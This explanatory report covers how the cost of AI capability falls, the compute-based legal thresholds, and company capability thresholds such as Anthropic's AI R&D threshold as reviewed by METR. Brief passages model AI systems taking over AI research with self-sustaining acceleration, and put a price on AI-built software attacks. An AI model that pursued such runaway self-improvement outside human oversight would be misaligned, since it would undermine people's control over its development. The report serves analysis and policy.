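Computing performance per dollar doesn't measure what the computation can do, which also depends on how good the training methods are. Someone who wants to misuse AI may not need to pay for training, because they can download an open-weight model and pay only to run it.

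## The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance

AI gets cheaper partly because chips do. Better training methods and better data also reduce the number of operations needed for a given result, and smaller models cost less to use. A mixed series, which records the fewest operations or dollars needed to reach a chosen test score, captures these savings.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score can keep falling for as long as people find savings, but the benchmark becomes less reliable over time. Once its questions have leaked into training data, a small model can reproduce memorized answers to problems that previously required a large model to solve. The recorded cost then falls even though nobody has found a better way to solve the problems.

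### Effective compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet as their fixed level. For 79.1% of test images, this 2012 network had the right label among its five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, trained a series of newer networks and counted the operations each one needed to match that score:

training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes.

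By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach the same performance. It used half as many operations per pass through the images and needed 22 times fewer passes. The compute required had halved every 16 months, or fallen by about 1.7× a year. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

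The total gain depends on small decisions, such as when to stop training. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44× to 30×, though the yearly rate would barely have changed, at 1.6×. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61× gain in three years.

They then combined the gain in efficiency with the growth in operations:

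effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as many operations as those of 2012, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimates that each operation was 25 times as effective. Together, these factors imply a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. This is an estimate of how many times more operations the methods of 2012 would have needed to match the models of 2018, with more data and larger networks but no new ideas. Nobody could run that experiment. The factor of 25 also comes from image recognition, while some of the largest systems of the time, such as AlphaZero, played games.

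Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low, because a fixed-score series can start only once somebody has reached the score. They suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to AlphaGo's level at Go could have taken 1,000 times as much compute, a saving that a series starting with AlphaGo leaves out.

### From 3× to 60× a year for language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of skill at predicting text has fallen. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the paper found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an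 interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar range of 2 to 6.

The true uncertainty is larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×. The method also assumed that all developers had equally good techniques at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

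*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the ECI, gives a newer estimate. For models built with the same methods and data, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(FLOP) + b,

where C is capability on their joined scale, k is how much extra compute adds and b is the quality of the methods and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted that improvement from compute alone would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about 6× a year.

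Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fall of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×, where 1× means no progress.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the analysis draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute required fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

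Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The post's best guess is a saving in compute of about 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Compounded, the ends of that range differ by a factor of 25 after one year and by more than 15,000 after three.

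It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between two fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that better training data, including text written by larger models, explains much of this gain. For example, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, because it learned from BERT's outputs. A series that counts only DistilBERT's training, and not BERT's, would show a more than thirtyfold reduction in training compute.

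### When the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. The total was less than 100× even after including estimates from other research for changes they couldn't test.

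They found most of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. Before the transformer, language models commonly used a design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, they estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on contributes another factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

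This is a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI estimates a gap of five orders of magnitude between the experiments and the largest runs they are meant to explain. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Tadepalli cites 6,930× for the same period, about twice the current figure.

If the finding holds, a single multiplier can't describe a method's efficiency gain at every scale. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as an old one at 10^18 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP it is 160 times as efficient. A company that adopts the method at 10^18 FLOP and scales up to 10^22 will appear to make 16-fold algorithmic progress along the way, even if it only buys more chips. A university that stays at 10^18 FLOP gets only the original factor of 10.

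The choice of reference method matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, so a statement that effective compute rose tenfold needs to name the reference method and the scale.

Scale seems to matter less for small models than for the best ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that the training compute of the top models in their data rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains in efficiency. Meanwhile, the least compute that reached a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell rapidly. There is also some evidence of progress at constant scale. OpenAI's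 gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older test of the same kind, and Epoch AI infers a gain of 2× to 5× a year from the comparison.

| Source | Fixed level | Models from | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's score on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | skill at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
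| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | skill at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | capability on the joined scale | up to 2025 | 6× |
| MIRI | score on a capability index | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The studies of recent models give the highest rates. Progress may have sped up, but these studies also include some gains from post-training, which the older ones left out.

### GPT-4's score for 12 cents

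A series in dollars reflects everything that lowers the price, including better algorithms, cheaper chips and lower profit margins. It is also easier to compile, because companies publish their prices even when they keep their training compute secret.

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as milestones and recorded the price of the cheapest model that matched each one. The price fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the milestone. One milestone was GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond:

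| Date | Cheapest model to score at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27× a year (312^(12/21) ≈ 27). Epoch AI reports 40× a year because it fits a line through all six prices, and that line starts at $53.03, well above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

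Neither rate describes the price decline very well. The price dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 in under eleven weeks and then by one more cent in seven months. If the series had ended in May 2024, the two endpoints would have given a rate of decline of about 130× a year.

The top of the range rests on even less evidence, a line fitted to four models. The price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on the same test was $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December. The fitted line falls about 53-fold over those seven months, or roughly 900× a year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are the most recent and may not last.

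The 33% milestone is also low. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25% at no cost. Phi 4 scored 53%, and the series cannot reflect the 20 points above the milestone.

### Paying per test instead of per token

Price per token can be misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. If a reasoning model costs a fifth as much per token as another model but uses 20 times as many tokens, it costs four times as much per question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They took token counts and scores from Epoch AI and multiplied the token counts by the lowest available prices, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website from April 2024 to November 2025. Their dataset has 138 data points from 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 from 19 models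 for SWE-bench Verified.

They fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score/(1 − score)) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The β₁ term allows for better models costing more, so β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price at a fixed score. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a careful buyer would ignore it.

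On this basis the price fell 5.3× a year for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7× a year for OTIS Mock AIME, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. *The Price of Progress* summarises this as 5× to 10× a year. For SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7× a year, but its interval of 0.7 to 32 extends below 1, so the price may not have fallen. Including the poor-value models lowers the three rates to 3.8×, 7.0× and 1.6×, respectively.

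The analysis starts with open-weight models alone, to separate better algorithms from the other causes of falling prices. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. As Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained in an earlier forum post, price cuts that come from shrinking margins must stop once prices get near cost, while technical progress can go on. Open-weight prices fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on the AIME imitation. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2× and 3.3×. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year for hardware would give 3.1×, so the choice of hardware series makes little difference.

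The result, about 3× a year, is close to the 2.7× for training, but the agreement may be partly luck. In the forum post, which used MMLU-Pro and prices per token, Gundlach and colleagues got 3× to 4× from a regression and about 12× from sorting models into bands by score.

Tadepalli gives another reason why running costs fall faster than algorithms improve. Developers can spend more on training a small model, or have it learn from a large one, and save money on each use. By one estimate, training with 10 to 100 times as much compute cuts the compute needed per use about tenfold. Part of the fall in price therefore comes from higher spending on training.

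How fast the price falls depends heavily on the score. When *The Price of Progress* groups models by their GPQA Diamond results, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. A likely explanation is that, at first, only large, expensive models reach a new level of performance, and the easiest savings come soon after. The price of reaching GPT-4's score followed this pattern, falling steeply and then hardly at all. If so, the price of a fixed level of performance doesn't fall at a constant rate, and a long record would need to start a new series every year or two.

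*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for finding that prices fell more slowly than Epoch AI found: it counts the tokens used, it has nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and it leaves out 2023 and early 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch AI's own data support the last reason. In April 2024 the cheapest model to match GPT-4 cost $0.50 per million tokens, and by mid-December the price was $0.12. That is a fall of roughly 8× a year, in line with the newer study and far below 40×.

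The data end in November 2025, before the rise in chip rental prices. If providers passed on a 60% rise in full, a 5× fall in the price of reaching a given score would shrink to about 3×.

### The newest models cost more to run

The cost of getting the best score rose even as the price of any given score fell. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the best available model on these benchmarks cost 3× to 18× more each year. The cost rose because the best models are larger and reason for longer, which takes more computation. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, the total cost rises tenfold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI.

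The range of 3× to 18× is rough because only seven models set a new record on GPQA Diamond in those 20 months, and only five did on each of the other two tests.

Some of the apparent progress on benchmarks therefore comes from extra spending. Among the good-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the analysis held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. It disappeared on GPQA Diamond when the analysis included only the seven record-setting models, but seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

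Higher running costs may slow AI development as well, because reinforcement learning needs enormous numbers of attempts and each one becomes more expensive.

### Who can afford which abilities

Dangerous abilities spread as the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls 3× a year from the original 2.1×10^25 FLOP, a developer three years later would need 7.8×10^23 FLOP. At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed, that would cost $0.9 million to $4.4 million, which a small company could afford. If the compute falls 10× a year, the developer would need 2.1×10^22 FLOP, which would cost $25,000 to $120,000, an amount a determined individual could afford.

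*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how this could let small, unmonitored computing clusters train catastrophically dangerous models. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, governments probably couldn't control dangerous models by controlling compute. Scale-dependent gains would delay this, because someone with little compute would benefit much less from modern methods than the frontier figures suggest.

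The price of use matters more to anyone misusing an existing model. If that price falls 5× to 10× a year, an attack on Firefox like those GLM-5.3 built for about $1,000 each would cost $100 to $200 a year later. However, the benchmarks in these price studies test science, mathematics and programming, and nobody has shown that the cost of attacks falls at the same rate.

The rising cost of the newest models, by contrast, can limit misuse, at least for a while. If a new ability initially costs $10,000 per use, few criminals will pay for it. The price takes about 16 months to reach $100 if it falls 31× a year, and almost three years if it falls 5× a year. Defenders could use that time to repair software or prepare in other ways. The delay offers no protection against governments and rich organisations, which can pay the initial price. *The Price of Progress* also warns that access to the best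 models may become more unequal, because many consumers who can use them today might not be able to afford them later.

The speed of these savings also affects the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and make progress accelerate by itself, because more research gets done when the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. In Tadepalli's model of this process, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

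Higher running costs also make dangerous abilities harder to discover. A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars for some models, and tests in which an agent works for hours can cost more. *The Price of Progress* notes that these costs are a burden for small academic groups, especially when they compare many models. Independent researchers may therefore barely be able to afford to test the newest models, even if they can test last year's thoroughly.

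## Legal limits set in compute and company limits set in capabilities

Most legal limits on AI models are set in training compute, while companies' own limits mostly describe dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. How closely these measures track risk matters a great deal, because a developer's duties depend on whether its model crosses the limit.

### The limits in law

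Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from attackers and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the limit as posing systemic risk.

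The 10^25 limit dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), of the news service MLex, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one, although the rules would become enforceable in August. The EU amended the Act in July. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the delay of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, the most significant change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, says the EU rolled back nothing already in force, so the limit should still stand.

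Under the Act's Recital 111, an explanatory passage, total training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, if the purpose is to improve the model before release. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, a third is 2×10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

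In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no model in use at the time had been trained with that much compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5×10^26 FLOP to train.

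California and New York have since adopted the same figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. It places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed a law with the same compute limit in December 2025.

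### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable, including at dangerous tasks such as hacking. People also use more capable models more widely, so a failure would have wider effects.

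Compute limits also let a regulator learn about a risky model before it exists, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Capability tests need a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can confirm this without revealing how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually end up with a weaker and less dangerous model. The rules don't reach small companies, because they can't afford such large runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $12 million to $56 million at the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed.

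Developers' secrecy about training compute has left many gaps in Epoch AI's record. This secrecy is less of a problem for a regulator, who can require developers to report the figure even when they don't publish it.

### Abilities that barely add to the count

Hooker thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed limit. None of the laws gives a reason for setting its limit at 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as leaking private training data, also get worse as models grow, even well below either limit.

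Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The 6-FLOP rule gives about 7×10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8×10^24 for Falcon, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute. That is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank two models by their FLOP.

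Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, a company whose models are subject to legal compute limits, describe three issues with how these limits count training compute. The first is that some operations add far more ability than others. OpenAI's o1 at its high setting scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. They think o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which likely used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If GPT-4o took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, o1 took at most about 4.2×10^25, so the legal count hardly changed. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer, which adds nothing to training compute.

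Their second issue is compute used outside pre-training and post-training. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU counts this compute, but the Biden order did not. Developers also train "reward models", which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks neither rule counts this compute, though the wording of the EU's Recital 111 looks broad enough to include it.

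The third issue is that models can become more capable after training. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by giving it tools and access to files. No count of training operations could include such improvements, however carefully a regulator defined it, because users and other companies can add tools later.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning then added little. Reasoning models made that advice outdated within months. The EU's broader count has held up better, although it still weights an operation used for reasoning the same as any other.

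### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger. They would therefore use the compute limit only to decide which models regulators examine. Crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which precautions the developer needs to take. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, provided it could lift any that proved unnecessary. Epoch AI takes a similar position because it expects new abilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute.

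This is a good answer to most of the objections. The developer of a harmless model above the limit has to do some testing and paperwork. If o1 and GPT-4o were both well above the limit and regulators tested both, it also doesn't matter much that o1 had only slightly more training compute.

The filter misses dangerous models below the limit. A regulator might never notice a small model that learned from a much stronger one, or a model built only for biology. Heim and Koessler think other laws partly cover such models. The argument also assumes that good capability tests are available for the second step, but they often aren't for the newest models.

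### How quickly a fixed limit ages

If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months (ln 10/ln 5 = 1.43 years). GPT-4's training compute was 2.1 times the EU limit in March 2023. On this trend, the largest run would have used 21 times the limit by August 2024 and 210 times by January 2026. Grok 4, the largest run known to outsiders, used 50 times the limit.

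Developers need fewer operations over time to reach any given ability. If the requirement falls 3× a year, it falls tenfold in about 25 months. A model that took 2×10^25 FLOP to train in mid-2024 was over the EU limit, but at that rate a developer could have matched it by mid-2026 with 2×10^24, a fifth of the limit. The newer model would be just as capable and presumably about as dangerous, but it would not trigger the duties that apply above the limit.

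Over time, a fixed compute limit covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, and it stops covering models with abilities that lawmakers originally wanted to catch. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower the limit. They say regulators might raise it if they learn that the models just above it pose little risk, or if cheaper chips bring small companies within its scope.

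*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will cross these limits. Kumar and Manning projected that total AI computing would grow about 4.1× a year and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, compared with about 30 in April 2025. Above 10^26 FLOP, they expect 45 to 148, with a median of 81, compared with two in April 2025.

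The number of models the EU has to supervise may differ from these forecasts. Some of the models will be available only in China, for example, and image generators may not count as general-purpose. But the database behind the forecast leaves out less prominent models, so the true number above the limit could be higher. Either way, a regulator who hired enough staff for 30 models would need several times as many people.

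Kumar and Manning also considered a limit that moves with the largest run. A limit covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number is stable because it depends on how developers divide their compute, not on how much they have. Suppose the largest run uses 20% of a year's training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%, each averaging a third as much compute as the largest. There are then 0.9/(0.2/3), or about 14, such models, whether total compute is 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP.

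A limit that moves with the largest training run is convenient for a regulator, but it has little to do with danger. A model that could help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one, except to the extent that society has had time to prepare. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5×10^25 FLOP, while a tenth of Nesov's guess for the largest run of 2026 is 1.3×10^26 FLOP.

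Hooker prefers a limit set at a percentile of the models released that year, combined with other measures in an index of risk. This would reduce the dependence on one secret figure, but the result would depend on what counts as a model. The top 5% of 100 models would include five. If developers released another 100 small models, it would include ten, five of which had been below the limit before.

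### Tests of danger that models have outgrown

Company limits describe the danger more directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

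Evaluators can't responsibly have someone build a weapon with a model's help, so they use safer and usually easier tasks. If a model fails an easier task, they can conclude that it would fail at the real one too. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the real task may still be beyond it. Once models saturate a test, evaluators can no longer use it to rule out the danger, so they have to find a harder test or use their judgement.

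Companies were already making such judgements in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a clearer case of saturation. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, quoted in LifeArchitect's *The Memo* (2026), that it had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. The tests could no longer help rule out the next level of autonomy, which would have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and released the model without those safeguards.

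The employees estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive, which means doing 1.3 to 8 times as much work. Some of the difference could come from the kind of work each person does, but estimates that vary this much are weak evidence about a particular threshold.

METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI slowed programmers down, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

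Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model had also saturated Anthropic's tests for cyberattacks. He thought releasing the model was probably right, but that Anthropic's system for making such decisions had broken down. He also thought every other company's system was worse. Anthropic's problems seem unusually visible partly because it publishes so much about them.

The biological thresholds have held up somewhat better. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives the same verdict for a more specific reason, which is that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. As long as the best models fail at something a weapons expert has to do well, evaluators can use that failure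 as evidence that the models fall below the threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate. Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The doubling can be one that Anthropic expects but has not observed.

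Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers. If half of all progress comes from more compute and half from better methods, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so tripling the speed of their work is not enough. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in better methods, or about nine times in this example. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easiest discoveries run out. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff were about 12.

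METR published its assessment of the pace at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The main measurement was a change in slope on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. These are the estimates of progress since October 2025, relative to the period from March 2024:

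| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the internal index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2× |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The figure is lower when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

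Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, that share implies that AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether this meets the threshold depends on the wording as well as the data. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 said in September that its measures showed no sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which sounds as if AI has to cause the whole doubling, but by Zinner's account of the policy, AI only has to cause a substantial part of it.

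Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. This is much more than outsiders usually get, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz says that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Results from unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

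An older figure shows how much can depend on rounding. Anthropic's August risk report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

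Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed between filings. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the system card's assessment concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's research as a whole.

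Relying on expectations makes sense for this kind of danger because a benchmark trend can show that research has sped up only after the research is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But the filing did not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how large a speed-up it expected or when. Outsiders cannot check an unpublished forecast the way they can rerun a test when they have access to the model and the questions.

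The practical consequences are also unclear, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating them. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work and search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, do ambitious security research, and publish risk reports for outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop the company from training its next model.

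### How the two kinds of limit fail

A compute limit goes out of date gradually and predictably. A legislature that chose 10^25 FLOP in 2023 could have estimated when the largest training runs would be a hundred times bigger and written a date for revising the limit into the law. Choosing the new limit is harder, because nobody knows how much compute corresponds to a given danger.

A capability limit can seem to work well until models get close to it, and then the tests stop giving useful answers. With Opus 4.6, the tests could no longer show Anthropic how close the model was to the threshold. Measurements can also be too uncertain to show whether a model has crossed the limit. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, for example, runs from almost no acceleration to well past the threshold.

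Different people also control the two kinds of limit. The EU can change its compute limit only through a slow public process. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for both AI research and new weapons since the previous report. Such changes can be improvements, but they make it hard to tell whether a model would have crossed last year's limit. The legal duty to inform investors may have helped make the November decision public. Zinner found the decision in the share prospectus and could find no separate announcement from the company.

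Used together, the two kinds of limit make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Even if every capability test is saturated, a regulator can use a compute limit to learn that a large model exists and who is training it, and can then demand the internal evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. A small developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs and has no safety policy could still fall outside both limits.
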